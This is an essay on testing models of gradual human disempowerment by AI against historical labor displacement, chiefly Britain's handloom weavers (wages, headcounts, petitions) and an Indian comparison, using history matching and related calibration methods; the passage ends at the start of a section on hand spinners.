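# Historical labor displacement episodes as quantitative targets for models of human disempowerment

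## What it means to test a disempowerment model against history

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could gradually lose control of their economies and governments to artificial intelligence, without any machine revolt, as AI systems take over the work that gave people their importance. A disempowerment model expresses this hypothesis as equations or a simulation in which people's income, economic importance and political influence fall and affect one another. Nobody has observed such a transition, so a model of it can't be checked directly. But displacement, in which a group loses its work to a machine or a cheaper source of supply, has happened many times on a smaller scale. Power looms displaced Britain's handloom weavers, and tractors displaced the draft horses of American farms. Historians have assembled figures spanning decades for some of these episodes, and a modeler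 can require a model to reproduce them before anyone relies on it to predict the future.

### The argument and its loop

Kulveit and co-authors named the hypothesis in 2025. They argue that AI could lead to disaster without the sudden break found in most earlier accounts, in which capable systems outmaneuver or betray the people in charge. On their account, institutions have served people tolerably well partly because institutions needed people. A government that depends on workers for taxes, and on citizens to staff its offices and armies, has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, regardless of their legal rights. That reason weakens once machines are more competitive than people in labor, decision making, art and even companionship, and each step in that direction can be an ordinary choice of the cheaper option.

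Not everyone accepts this argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios and their mechanisms, points out that these accounts assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose ground. The argument also depends heavily on what "partly" means. People could lose their jobs and keep most of their power if their influence rests mainly on law, habit or property ownership, but not if it rests mainly on the need for their labor. A model is useful for estimating how much it rests on each.

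Any model of the argument has to contain a feedback loop. Machines reduce both the income of workers in an occupation and the number who remain in it. A poorer and smaller group has less influence over political decisions. It therefore wins less protection, such as tariffs, relief payments or limits on the machines, and its income falls further.

Whether this loop is a nuisance or a catastrophe depends on its coupling strengths, the parameters that set how strongly one quantity moves another. Take a stripped-down linear version that ignores numbers. Each 1 percent fall in income lowers voice by *a* percent, and each 1 percent fall in voice lowers income by *b* percent. Now let machines cut income by 10 percent. The first trip round the loop takes off another 10*ab* percent, the next trip 10(*ab*)² percent, and so on. As long as *ab* is below 1, the total comes to

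$$\frac{10}{1-ab} \text{ percent.}$$

The same causal story leads to different outcomes depending on the values of *a* and *b*. If both are 0.5, the 10 percent loss grows to about 13 percent and levels off. If both are 0.9, it grows to about 53 percent. If *ab* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the decline continues until something outside the loop stops it.

Even the signs of the effects are uncertain. People whose incomes fall sometimes organize, riot or attract sympathy, and legislators sometimes compensate them. In that case a fall in income raises voice, *a* is negative, and the loop reduces the loss.

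### Why AI data cannot supply the coupling strengths

The AI economy itself, the natural place to look for *a* and *b*, offers little evidence about them so far. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that AI's effects on the labor market have been relatively muted in the macroeconomic data, even as measured use has grown rapidly. They consider this equally consistent with the effects staying small and with a much larger change having only just begun. In their modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment by 2030. In their extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers (roughly, people in management, professional, sales and office jobs) is unemployed by then, and labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so data up to 2026 can hardly distinguish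 between them.

That is only the economic half of the loop. Korinek and colleagues state that their framework leaves out political economy, so even a perfect fit to wages in the coming years would not show how wages affect political voice. The political response to an economic shock may also take decades to appear, because elections come every few years and a subsidy can outlast the people who fought for it.

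*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, in which a person may come away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically their own. The paper connects this to the scenario of Kulveit and co-authors, which it describes as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Records of individual AI use can help count such conversations, but those counts can't be converted into an estimate of how closely income and votes are coupled.

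Modelers therefore borrow rates from research on other subjects. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models the decay of institutions' capacity to contest AI decisions, and takes its two main decay rates from studies of outsourcing, privatization and skill loss. The ranges are wide. With full delegation to AI and complete disuse of human judgment, the slow setting removes 5 percent of the remaining capacity each year and reaches the point of no return after 40–50 years, while the fast setting removes 30 percent a year and reaches it after 8–12. Some of the support for these rates is also weak. Sahoo uses a 10–15 percent monthly decline in people's accuracy at correcting an AI to support an annual rate of about the same size, although a loss of 10 percent a month compounds to 72 percent over a year.

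Past labor displacements are a better source of targets for disempowerment models because in some of them a single group's income, size and voice all changed, and the outcome is known.

### Targets, and two ways to use them

A target is a measured historical pattern, with a stated margin of error, that a model must reproduce to be kept. "The weavers became poor" is not a target, because almost any model can produce poverty at some point. A trajectory, which is the course of a single quantity over time, such as weekly wages by year, can be a target if it has a stated margin of error. The modeler must then choose a tolerance, which is how far the model's output may differ from the historical figure before the model is rejected. This choice largely determines the result of the test, because no model matches the historical figures exactly and any model will pass if the tolerance is large enough.

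One standard method is approximate Bayesian computation. The modeler draws a parameter value at random from a plausible range chosen beforehand, runs the model, and keeps the value if the output is within a set tolerance of the data. After many repetitions, the kept values show which settings are probable given the data. Sunnåker, Busetto and colleagues (2013) give a small example in *Approximate Bayesian Computation*. A system flips between two states, the observed record contains 6 flips, and the unknown is the chance of a flip at each step. Five random draws give simulated records with 8, 13, 9, 6 and 9 flips. With a tolerance of 2, only the draws that gave 8 and 6 flips are kept, and they correspond to flip chances of 0.08 and 0.43. A real application would need far more than five draws. If the tolerance is so loose that every draw is kept, the method returns the range the modeler started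 with.

*Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method always returns a distribution of parameter values, even when the model and the data are in fundamental conflict. This is awkward for testing a disempowerment model, which may well be fundamentally wrong in ways its modeler would want to discover.

History matching suits that purpose better. It discards every parameter setting whose output lies too far from the data, given all known sources of error, and it can end with nothing left. Researchers have used it on oil reservoirs, the climate, galaxy formation and epidemics, and Iskauskas and colleagues apply it to simulations of particle collisions. The reasoning has three steps. An observation equals the real value plus a measurement error. The real value equals the model's output plus a model error,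 since even a good model with the right parameters leaves things out. So the gap between output and observation contains both errors, and if the two are independent their variances add (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical size of an error). Dividing the gap by its typical size gives the implausibility of a setting:

$$I = \frac{|\text{model output} - \text{observation}|}{\sqrt{\text{observation variance} + \text{model-error variance}}}$$

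Modelers usually discard a setting when *I* exceeds 3. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) traces this cutoff to Pukelsheim's 1994 result that, for any continuous distribution with a single peak, at least 95 percent of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean. The modeler therefore does not need to know the exact shape of the errors.

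Suppose weekly pay in some trade fell from an index of 100 to 50 over twenty years. The sources are patchy, so the observation has a standard deviation of 6 points. The model leaves out harvests and wars, and its builder estimates the model error at 8 points. The denominator is therefore √(36 + 64) = 10. A parameter setting that yields a final index of 41 has an implausibility of 0.9 and is kept, as is one that yields 72, with an implausibility of 2.2. A setting that yields 85 has an implausibility of 3.5 and is rejected. If the builder had assumed a perfect model, the denominator would have been 6, and the setting that yields 72 would also have been rejected, with an implausibility of 3.7.

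The assumed model error is a judgment, and it can decide whether a model setting is ruled out. A builder can always save a model by assuming a larger error. The only real protection is to fix the figure, with reasons, before running the comparison. A setting that remains afterward has not passed in any strong sense. Iskauskas and colleagues call such settings "not-yet-ruled-out", because a low score can mean either that the output is close to the data or that the errors are large. When no setting remains, *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* advises revisiting both the model and its assumed error.

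The two methods also combine. McCulloch, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, first used history matching to clear away hopeless settings and then approximate Bayesian computation on the remainder. On a model of territorial birds this roughly halved the number of runs. They also applied it to a simulation of Scottish cattle farms over 13 years, which is closer in kind to a displaced occupation. (Anyone who copies their formula should know that it lacks the square root while the cutoff stays at 3. Read literally, that is a much stricter test, equal to a cutoff of about 1.7 in the version above.)

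### Several weak patterns at once

With a denominator of 10 points, the invented example keeps every setting that yields an index between 20 and 80. A single target this imprecise excludes very little, and historical targets are often this imprecise. McCulloch and colleagues describe the related problem of equifinality, where different parameter values produce the same output, so a good match does not identify the mechanism behind it.

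Ecologists met this difficulty early because they also work with rough data and complicated systems. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) sets out a strategy for dealing with it. The modeler requires one model to reproduce several patterns at once, preferably of different kinds and on different scales, and uses each pattern as a filter, even if it is imprecise.

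A model can match historical patterns one by one and still fail to match them together, because each pattern may require a different setting. Suppose the invented trade also lost 60 percent of its workers over those twenty years, and suppose one parameter in the model governs how readily workers leave when pay falls. With a high value, the model reproduces the loss of workers, but those who remain become scarce and their pay hardly drops. With a low value, pay collapses as it did in the trade, but far too many workers stay. No single value reproduces both patterns, so the model fails when tested against them together. The failure also suggests that something missing from the model, perhaps a machine that kept getting cheaper, was both driving workers out and holding pay down.

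For history matching, *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) scores each setting by its largest implausibility across all outputs, so a setting has to satisfy every target and an excellent fit on income cannot make up for a terrible one on numbers.

Testing a model against many patterns has limits. Two wage series that rest on the same employer's ledger count as only one pattern. The choice of patterns is also open to argument. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* observes that experts tend to favor the patterns they know, and recommends that modelers state which ones they used and why. *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases* (2018) found that a small addition to a model can greatly increase the amount of data this kind of calibration requires. Since only a handful of historical episodes are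 available, this is a strong argument for small models.

### Measuring income, numbers and voice

Income is harder to measure than it seems. The usual measures are wage rates, weekly or annual earnings, and labor's share of total income, and they can give very different results. A piece rate, which is pay per unit of output, can fall while a worker maintains the same earnings by working longer hours. Money wages can fall while food prices fall faster, so long series need a price index, which adds its own errors.

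Labor's share of income can fall while wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialized economies the share is above the level that would maximize wages, so a technology that lowered the share would raise wages. The result assumes competitive markets, and it may not hold where employers' market power is what pushes the share down. Wages measure how well workers live, while the share is closer to a measure of how much production depends on them, which is the subject of Kulveit and co-authors' argument. For a single displaced occupation, the best measure is usually the real earnings of the people in it, compared with their outside option, the best income they could earn elsewhere. Economy-wide averages can hide the damage. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent below their path without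 AI, while wages in all other occupations end up 34 percent above theirs.

Numbers come from censuses, employers' records and, for the older cases, contemporaries' guesses. A headcount combines incumbents, who are already in the occupation when the machine arrives, with entrants, who would have joined later, and the two groups can fare very differently. An occupation can halve in size because employers dismiss workers, or without dismissals if older workers retire and young people go elsewhere. Both produce the same employment curve, but they cause very different amounts of hardship and presumably lead to different politics.

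Voice is the hardest to measure. The usual indicators are the right to vote, seats in a legislature, votes cast there, laws won and public money received. All of these except public money change in steps, whereas wages can change gradually. A group without the vote cannot lose it, so an episode involving such a group may show no fall in voice however strong the coupling. Public money is easier to chart but harder to interpret, since a government may pay a group because it is powerful or because it is destitute. Voice also differs from bargaining power, which is a group's power to win terms from employers by striking or otherwise. A union that can close a port may win excellent terms without allies in the legislature, and a model that merges voice with bargaining power will get such a case wrong.

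### Four tests of a good target

Most historical episodes that make good stories about machines and workers don't make good quantitative targets. An episode should meet four conditions before a modeler uses it to reject a model.

1. There must be a real series: measurements at several dates, made at the time or carefully rebuilt from records of the time. Two endpoints with a smooth line between them contain no information about speed or timing, and an interpolated curve only tests whether the model agrees with whoever drew it.

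2. The error must be known, at least roughly. Without an observation variance the implausibility formula has no denominator. Where two historians reconstruct the same wage and differ by 20 percent, their disagreement gives a first estimate of the error.

3. The cause must be identifiable. If pay fell because of a machine, a war and a wave of new arrivals all together, a modeler who credits the whole fall to the machine will estimate a coupling that is too strong. A comparison group helps a lot here, such as similar towns that the machine reached later.

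4. The mechanism must be one that could recur. The draft horses left excellent records, but horses never voted or went on strike, and their owners decided how many to breed. Their case can test how fast a cheaper substitute empties an occupation. It has no bearing on how income moves voice.

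## Handloom weavers in Britain, 1788–1862

Handloom weavers made cloth on looms worked by hand and foot, usually in their own cottages. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid them by the piece. Britain's cotton industry had 184,000 handloom weavers in 1806 and 240,000 in 1820. By 1862 only 3,000 were left, and steam-driven power looms in factories made nearly all the cloth. The weavers petitioned and marched against their decline, so their case has some bearing on political voice as well as on income and employment.

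The main figures come from G. H. Wood, a statistician who in 1910 published yearly wages from 1806 and headcounts at intervals from 1788. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) use both series in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* to ask why the economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery, and what the historian E. P. Thompson later added. Allen (2017) presents the headcounts in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* alongside the number of power looms and the share of cotton cloth woven on them. Wages are in old pence (d), 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound. Rows that span several years combine figures from neighboring dates.

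| Year | Handloom weavers (Wood) | Weekly wage (Wood) | Power looms (Allen) | Cloth woven by power (Allen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | hundreds | 0% |
| 1812–13 | 212,000 | – | 2,400 | 1% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1830–32 | 240,000, then 227,000 | 75d | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | – | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | – | – |
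| 1845–47 | 53,000 | – | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 249,627 | 97% |
| 1860–62 | 3,000 | – | 400,000 | 100% |

### The boom that paid for the power loom

In the 1780s mechanized spinning began to produce cheap yarn, and there were too few weavers to weave it. Allen estimates that the number of cotton weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 95,000 in 1792, and pay eventually rose too. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 percent of a building laborer's wage. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned 93 percent more than they would have at that ratio, the kind of excess economists call a rent.

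Allen's main argument is that the rent made the power loom worth building. Edmund Cartwright patented a mechanical loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 without producing a profitable machine. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first profitable one in 1802. It averaged only 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, against 65 for a good handloom weaver. It could still compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and the women who minded it earned less than handloom weavers. A new machine that stiffened the yarn with flour before weaving also let one weaver and an assistant run two looms.

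Allen uses a cost model to estimate how fast a power loom had to run to compete with a handloom. Between 1800 and 1817, a piece of standard printing cloth sold for about 300d, and at that price the model's break-even speed is 33 picks a minute, just below the speed of Horrocks's loom. If weavers had still earned 70 percent of a laborer's wage, the same cloth would have sold for 245d and the break-even speed would have been about 70 picks a minute, which no loom reached until shortly before Richard Roberts's improved loom of 1822. Without the boom in weavers' pay, inventors would have faced nearly two more decades of unprofitable development, and Allen thinks the power loom might never have been invented.

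That last step relies heavily on one cost model, but the gap between the two speeds is fairly robust. In the first version of the paper, Allen (2016) assumed that weavers had originally earned as much as building laborers, and still got break-even speeds of 36 to 38 with the boom and about 64 without it. Allen (2018) kept the argument in the published article. Ulster's linen industry offers a partial check. Its weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s because Irish labor was so cheap, even though cotton power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen. Manufacturers turned to power looms in the 1850s, after the Famine had shrunk the workforce and wages had risen.

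High pay encouraged mechanization. Falling pay then presumably kept the handloom in use longer, since manufacturers had little reason to buy machinery when people would do the work for almost nothing. A disempowerment model based only on the simple loop between income and voice leaves out this effect of pay on adoption. A model that takes the adoption curve as given can reproduce the weavers' decline, but it can't show how falling pay slowed the switch to machines.

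### Pay fell first, and numbers a generation later

Weavers earned twice as much as cotton factory hands in 1806, when the factory wage was 121d a week. By 1820 the factory wage was 124d and the weavers were earning about a fifth less than that. Over those fourteen years the half-life of their pay was

$$\frac{14 \times \ln 2}{\ln(240/99)} \approx 11 \text{ years.}$$

Between 1820 and 1830 the half-life lengthened to about 25 years. A model with a constant rate of decline will miss this bend.

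Between 1806 and 1820, weavers' pay fell 59 percent while their number rose 30 percent. The total wage bill, calculated as pay times the number of weavers, fell about 46 percent, from £184,000 a week to £99,000. The number of weavers stayed at its peak until 1831, then fell with a half-life of about seven years until 1847. Pay had halved before 1820, but the number of weavers did not halve until about 1840.

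The lag of two decades or more between the fall in weavers' pay and the fall in their numbers is probably the most useful target in this episode. In 1820, the headcount alone would have suggested a healthy, growing trade. A model cannot reproduce this lag if its workers leave promptly when pay drops, or if it uses employment as its only sign of displacement.

The flat top of the curve is somewhat suspect, though, because Wood gives exactly 240,000 weavers for 1820, 1823, 1824, 1825 and 1831. This looks like one estimate carried forward, so the series can't show whether numbers peaked in 1820 or in 1828. The finding of a long delay doesn't depend on these figures, because evidence Parliament heard in the 1830s also points to between 200,000 and 250,000 weavers at the start of that decade.

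### How much of the fall belongs to the machine

In 1820 handloom weavers still wove 90 percent of the cloth, yet 85 percent of the fall in their pay between 1806 and 1830 had already happened. These dates don't support the usual account, in which power looms arrived and weavers' pay collapsed as a direct result. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 2026), a short restatement of Acemoglu and Johnson's work, gives an account almost as simple, in which the power loom spread between 1800 and 1820 and wages collapsed as a result.

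Much of the fall in handloom weavers' earnings came even earlier. Acemoglu and Johnson put the average wage of all cotton workers, in factories and cottages, at 150d in 1815. Since factory hands earned about 120d, handloom weavers must have been earning roughly 165d, some 30 percent less than in 1806, when power looms made about 1 percent of the cloth. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were falling from about 1800, before Horrocks had his patent. Weekly earnings for one better-paid cloth, which power looms did not yet make, fell from 20 shillings in 1804–11 to 8s 9d in 1818–25, according to figures a parliamentary committee collected in 1835. Direct competition from power looms can't explain that fall, though weavers pushed out of plainer cloths may have crowded into this one.

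Duncan Bythell, whose 1969 book is the standard history of the weavers, put more weight on overcrowding in the trade and on the swings of war and commerce. Plain weaving was easy to learn and cheap to set up. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes so many farm laborers leaving for the loom that farmers had to raise wages to keep any. Trade shocks also cut earnings sharply. Near Colne, in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but just under 27 in 1816, as the Napoleonic Wars ended. No plausible number of new power looms could have almost halved the family's income in two years.

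For easy entry to explain the whole fall in weavers' pay, a 30 percent rise in their numbers would have had to cut pay by 59 percent, which is a large effect but not an impossible one. On Allen's figures, the yarn in a 300d piece of cloth cost about 189d, so the weaver's pay and the manufacturer's other costs came to little more than a third of the price. Halving the weaver's pay would therefore make the cloth less than a fifth cheaper. This would create only a little more work, so a modest surplus of weavers could push pay down a long way. But this reasoning holds the demand for cloth constant, and cotton grew from 4–5 percent of British GDP in 1805–07 to 7–8 percent in 1811–13, which should have held pay up. Entry probably caused much of the fall, but the postwar slump and, toward the end of the period, the power loom also contributed.

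Weavers were vulnerable to any shock because they lived on what was left of the price of a piece after the yarn had been paid for. If that price falls 18 percent, from 300d to 245d, and the yarn costs the same, the weaver's income falls by half.

The case that the power loom caused the weavers' decline is much stronger after 1820. Bythell himself dates the power loom's wide use to the 1820s. In 1827 Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration described a "gradual but certain" transition from hand-loom to power-loom that was changing the condition of the manufacturing districts. Its report is excerpted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (2017). By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could weave as much cloth as fifteen cottage weavers.

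Allen dates the collapse in wages to the 1820s, with employment following in the 1830s and 1840s, while Acemoglu and Johnson have real wages more than halving between 1806 and 1820. Part of the gap comes from differences in measurement. Allen estimates the earnings of a good, fully employed man from the price of a particular cloth, whereas Wood's series is an average for the whole trade. Local records partly support Allen. Near Oldham the wage for a 63-hour week fell from 13s 9d in 1814 to 9s in 1820, recovered slightly, and was down to 5s by 1830, so the proportional loss was larger after 1820. But Allen also ends the golden age in 1817 and says the weavers' fortunes turned after Waterloo, so the two accounts disagree less than their main dates suggest. The collapse was well under way by 1820, and power looms then prevented any recovery.

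Power looms' share of output rose by 10 percentage points between 1806 and 1820, while pay fell by 141d. By 1832 the share had risen another 45 points, but pay had fallen by only about 24d more. No fixed response of pay to adoption fits both periods. A safer model would take the trade shocks and the entry of new weavers as external inputs, use power looms to explain only the changes in pay after about 1820, and include a floor near subsistence below which pay could hardly fall.

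### How far to trust the figures

Wood estimated weekly wages from piece rates, which requires a figure for how many pieces a weaver finished each week. Output varied widely between weavers and probably rose as rates fell, because people worked longer to make up the difference. By one account, a weaver in the good years worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. By the 1830s, the common impression was that weavers worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. The fall in weekly earnings therefore understates the fall in hourly pay.

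Those 40 shillings are also twice Wood's figure for 1806, so the size of the measured decline depends heavily on the starting point. Acemoglu and Johnson's estimate that real earnings had dropped by 1820 to about a quarter of their golden-age level relies on a peak before the annual series begins. Wood was uneasy even about the 1806 figure. *Working-class "Progress" in Lancashire*, a socialist article, quotes his warning that it would take "very sound evidence" to show that cotton workers' average wages were as high in 1806 as in 1890, which the series implies.

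Much of the evidence reached Parliament because weavers were asking for help, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their hardship. Hansard, the parliamentary record, reports that in May 1834 the MP John Maxwell spoke of the distress of 500,000 handloom weavers. This is more than twice Wood's count, though Maxwell may have included weavers of wool, linen and silk. The weavers probably exaggerated the fall in wages only modestly, since observers with no sympathy for them reported the same decline. The 1835 committee's average wages work out at 240d a week for 1804–11, 105d for 1818–25 and 76d for 1825–32. Wood gives 240d, 99d and 75d for dates within those periods. These numbers are so close that the committee and Wood may well share a source, in which case their figures count as one piece of evidence.

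Historians disagree sharply about the cost of living after 1815, but weavers' nominal pay fell so far that the choice of price index hardly changes the estimated fall in their real pay. On Allen's index, consumer prices rose by only about 10 percent between the early 1800s and the early to mid-1820s. The 1835 committee reached the same conclusion with a cruder measure, the average weight of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat that a week's earnings would buy, which fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

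The headcounts are also uncertain. For the early years, Allen estimates the number of weavers by dividing the yarn woven by hand by a fixed 300 pounds per weaver per year, so if weavers were working harder, their extra output looks like extra weavers. This gives 95,000 weavers for 1792, but Wood's estimate is already 108,000 for 1788. It is also unclear who counted as a weaver. According to Hansard, the manufacturer and MP John Fielden told the Commons in December 1837 that 876 Manchester families depended on 1,740 looms, about two per family. Wives and older children worked many of these looms.

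History matching requires an estimate of the observation error in the wage data. Comparing Wood's series with the local ones gives a rough estimate. Between 1820 and 1830 Wood's wage fell by 24 percent, while earnings near Colne and Oldham fell by 42 and 44 percent. With 1806 set at 100, Wood's index for 1830 is 31, but the local rates of decline would put it at 23 or 24. An observation error of about 8 points is therefore a reasonable starting value. The uncertainty in the 1806 figure is additional.

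### Why the weavers stayed

In the 1820s, a builder's helper in England earned about 27d a day and a farm worker 21d or 22d. Six days of work would have paid the helper about 160d and the farm worker about 130d, while a handloom weaver earned less than 100d a week. Both jobs had come to pay more than weaving, but the number of weavers hardly changed for a decade.

Historians give two kinds of explanation for why weavers stayed in the trade. One is that they valued their independence, since they chose their own hours and worked among their families. Thompson argued that they resisted the power-loom sheds until poverty left them no choice, because entering one meant becoming a mere "hand". David Landes called them obstinate for refusing the better-paid discipline of the factory. The other explanation is that there were too few other jobs. In 1820 cotton factories employed only 11,000 people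 in weaving, and total factory employment in cotton had grown by just 36,000 since 1806. Mill owners also preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Enclosure had reduced the common land that might have supported a return to farming.

The timing favors the second explanation, at least for the first two decades. Factory jobs in cotton rose from 187,000 in 1831 to 259,000 in 1839, while the number of handloom weavers fell by 105,000. If weavers had stayed in the trade mainly because they were attached to working at home, we would not expect their numbers to fall just as factories were hiring. But these totals don't track individuals, so they can't show how many weavers took factory jobs themselves, sent their children to the mill or died.

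A trade can keep its numbers for a decade only if newcomers replace the workers who die or leave. The plateau therefore implies that young people were still taking up the handloom when it paid less than farm work, perhaps because a family that already owned a loom could put a child to work on it at almost no cost. A model that stops recruitment as soon as pay falls below the outside option will empty the trade about twenty years too early.

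### Whether anyone else gained enough to offset the loss

Cotton was the most innovative industry in Britain, and its factories created work. Between 1806 and 1820 their weekly wage bill rose by nearly £20,000, but this was less than a quarter of the £85,000 that handloom weavers lost. The average wage across the industry fell from about 200d to 108d. Factory workers' real wages also fell, by about 10 percent, because prices rose a little faster than their pay.

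Estimates of real wages elsewhere in the British economy depend on which historian's prices one uses. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that real wages across the economy were largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s and probably did not start to rise until the 1830s. In coal mining, a growing industry, Northumberland hewers earned about 2.7 shillings a day in both 1800–02 and 1822. For 1815 to 1851, Gregory Clark's index gives a 51 percent rise in real wages, while the indices of Charles Feinstein and Allen give 21 and 25 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's, largely because of how Clark handles the price of bread. Even on Clark's estimate, the gains came late for someone who was already weaving in 1806, and they went to other people. Allen finds that the real earnings of Lancashire building laborers rose steadily, and by mid-century they earned three or four times as much as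 a handloom weaver.

Ricardo seems to have drawn a similar lesson at the time. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labor. Two years later he retracted that view in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy*, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labor. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers changed his mind. This is plausible, since he sat on the committee that examined poor relief and the weavers' protests were hard to miss, but no document confirms it. Acemoglu and Johnson's larger claim is that Ricardo's explanation was incomplete. Whether workers share in the gains from a machine also depends on their power over employers and the state, which was Thompson's subject, and the weavers had very little such power.

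### Petitions, Peterloo and the vote

Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and hardly any of them were weavers. Weavers also had little bargaining power. Until 1824 the law forbade workers to combine for higher wages, and nobody enforced it against factory owners who agreed not to hire one another's former workers.

The weavers' remaining option was to petition Parliament. It had passed an Arbitration Act for pay disputes in the cotton trade, but the act was ineffective, and the weavers failed to get the amendments they wanted. In 1808 they asked for a legal minimum wage. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, many employers were willing to accept one, since small masters with little capital were doing most of the price cutting. Parliament refused. In 1809 it awarded Cartwright £10,000 for infringements of his power-loom patents. Public money received is one possible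 measure of political voice, and by that measure Cartwright had more than the 200,000 weavers.

By 1818–19 grievances over pay had turned into demands for political reform. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for wider representation, and cavalry charged the crowd, killing more than a dozen in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson see a clear connection between the massacre and the weavers' discontent. In the short run the meeting set the reformers back, because Parliament responded with the Six Acts, which restricted public meetings and the radical press.

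The 1832 Reform Act gave few weavers the vote, but it gave seats to towns such as Bolton and Oldham, whose members could bring the weavers' case to the Commons. In March 1834 Colonel Torrens presented three petitions from Bolton asking for an inquiry and suggesting local boards as a remedy. According to Hansard, 10,000 people had signed the first, the magistrates and clergy the second, and 45 manufacturers the third. The Commons appointed a select committee that year. Hansard records that Maxwell moved to reappoint it in March 1835, with a petition signed by 12,000 weavers at Perth. The committee took a great deal of evidence, and in July the House debated a proposal for boards that would set wages. One speaker in that debate, reported in Hansard's *hand loom weavers*, conceded that free trade was a fine principle but pointed out that the Corn Laws still protected others. The weavers did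 not get their boards, and a royal commission that re-examined the trade recommended no support for wages in 1841.

Many weavers then joined Chartism, the mass campaign for votes for all men that began in 1838. Parliament rejected its mass petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. Large numbers of urban working men gained the vote only in 1867, five years after Wood's count of handloom weavers had fallen to 3,000.

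The weavers' voice stayed close to zero throughout when measured by laws won. Their access improved, from a refusal in 1808 to committees and commissions in the 1830s, while their pay fell. Neither measure can be used to estimate how strongly income affects voice, because the first was already too low to fall and the second improved more because of parliamentary reform than because of changes in weavers' wages. The effect of voice on income cannot be estimated either, because no wage law was ever tried. The episode is evidence against the assumption that severe, well-documented poverty will by itself win protection for a group without the vote. Magistrates, clergy and even employers sympathized with the weavers, but Parliament still left their wages to the market.

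### What happened where weavers could leave

South Asia offers a clean comparison, which Britain does not, for testing whether displaced weavers protested less when they could find decent work elsewhere. Cheap cloth from British mills displaced handloom weavers there too. Hai (2022), in *The Politics of Obsolescence*, assembled data on 371 towns that had specialized in handloom weaving before the nineteenth century. During the American Civil War, the Union blockade cut off Britain's main supply of raw cotton, and the price at Liverpool rose from 6.88d a pound in February 1861 to 31.5d in July 1864. Indian towns with suitable soil and a railway to the coast could profit by growing cotton, while otherwise similar towns could not.

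Hai scored each town's opportunity to adjust by combining its suitability for cotton with its access to ports during the boom. The outcome was the number of local events in 1905 for the Swadeshi movement, a boycott of British goods that urged Indians to buy Indian cloth. Hai compared 360 towns within the same provinces, adjusting for population, trade costs and several other differences.

Hai found that demand for protection was higher in towns where former weavers had more opportunity to find new work, contrary to the standard expectation. A town with one standard deviation more opportunity held 21 percent more Swadeshi events and was about 10 percentage points more likely to hold any, on a base of 22 percent. The opportunity seems to have been real, since farm wages in such towns were about 3 percent higher from the 1870s to the 1890s and fewer of the towns were still prominent weaving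 centers in 1900. Hai argues that former weavers had lost identity and independence as well as income. The effect was larger in districts with more members of weaving castes, for whom the craft was part of an inherited identity, and in places where landlords controlled the land, so that independent artisans became dependent laborers.

The boom towns were no more likely than other towns to have joined the uprising of 1857, which suggests they were not simply more rebellious to begin with. A more serious problem is that, according to Hai's presentation slides, the same opportunity is associated with an increase in events about two-thirds as large among about 1,000 towns that had *not* specialized in weaving, though the estimate is imprecise. Some of the effect may therefore come from being a well-connected cotton town, whether or not the town had specialized in weaving. The study also counts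 events in towns forty years after the boom, not the choices of individual weavers, many of whom had died by then.

Even with those doubts, the result fits poorly with any model in which a better outside option automatically reduces a displaced group's mobilization. The coupling between income and mobilization may be weak, or even positive, when the new job brings a loss of standing. Mobilization also does not by itself give a group political voice. In 1905 Indians could hold as many meetings as they liked, but the British administration controlled the tariff.

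## Hand spinners, threshing machines and rural revolt in England, 1770–1834

The cheap factory yarn that set off the handloom weavers' boom also destroyed the work of hand spinners, a much larger group. Until the 1770s, women and children all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn at home, and one weaver could need as many as ten spinners, according to the economic historian Burnette. Machines had taken over all of this work by the 1830s. Meanwhile, threshing machines were taking winter work from farm laborers, often in the same villages, and in 1830 the laborers rioted. The figures for the spinners are poor, but those for the riots are much better and allow an estimate of how displaced workers without the vote affected a national election.

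### The largest job outside farming

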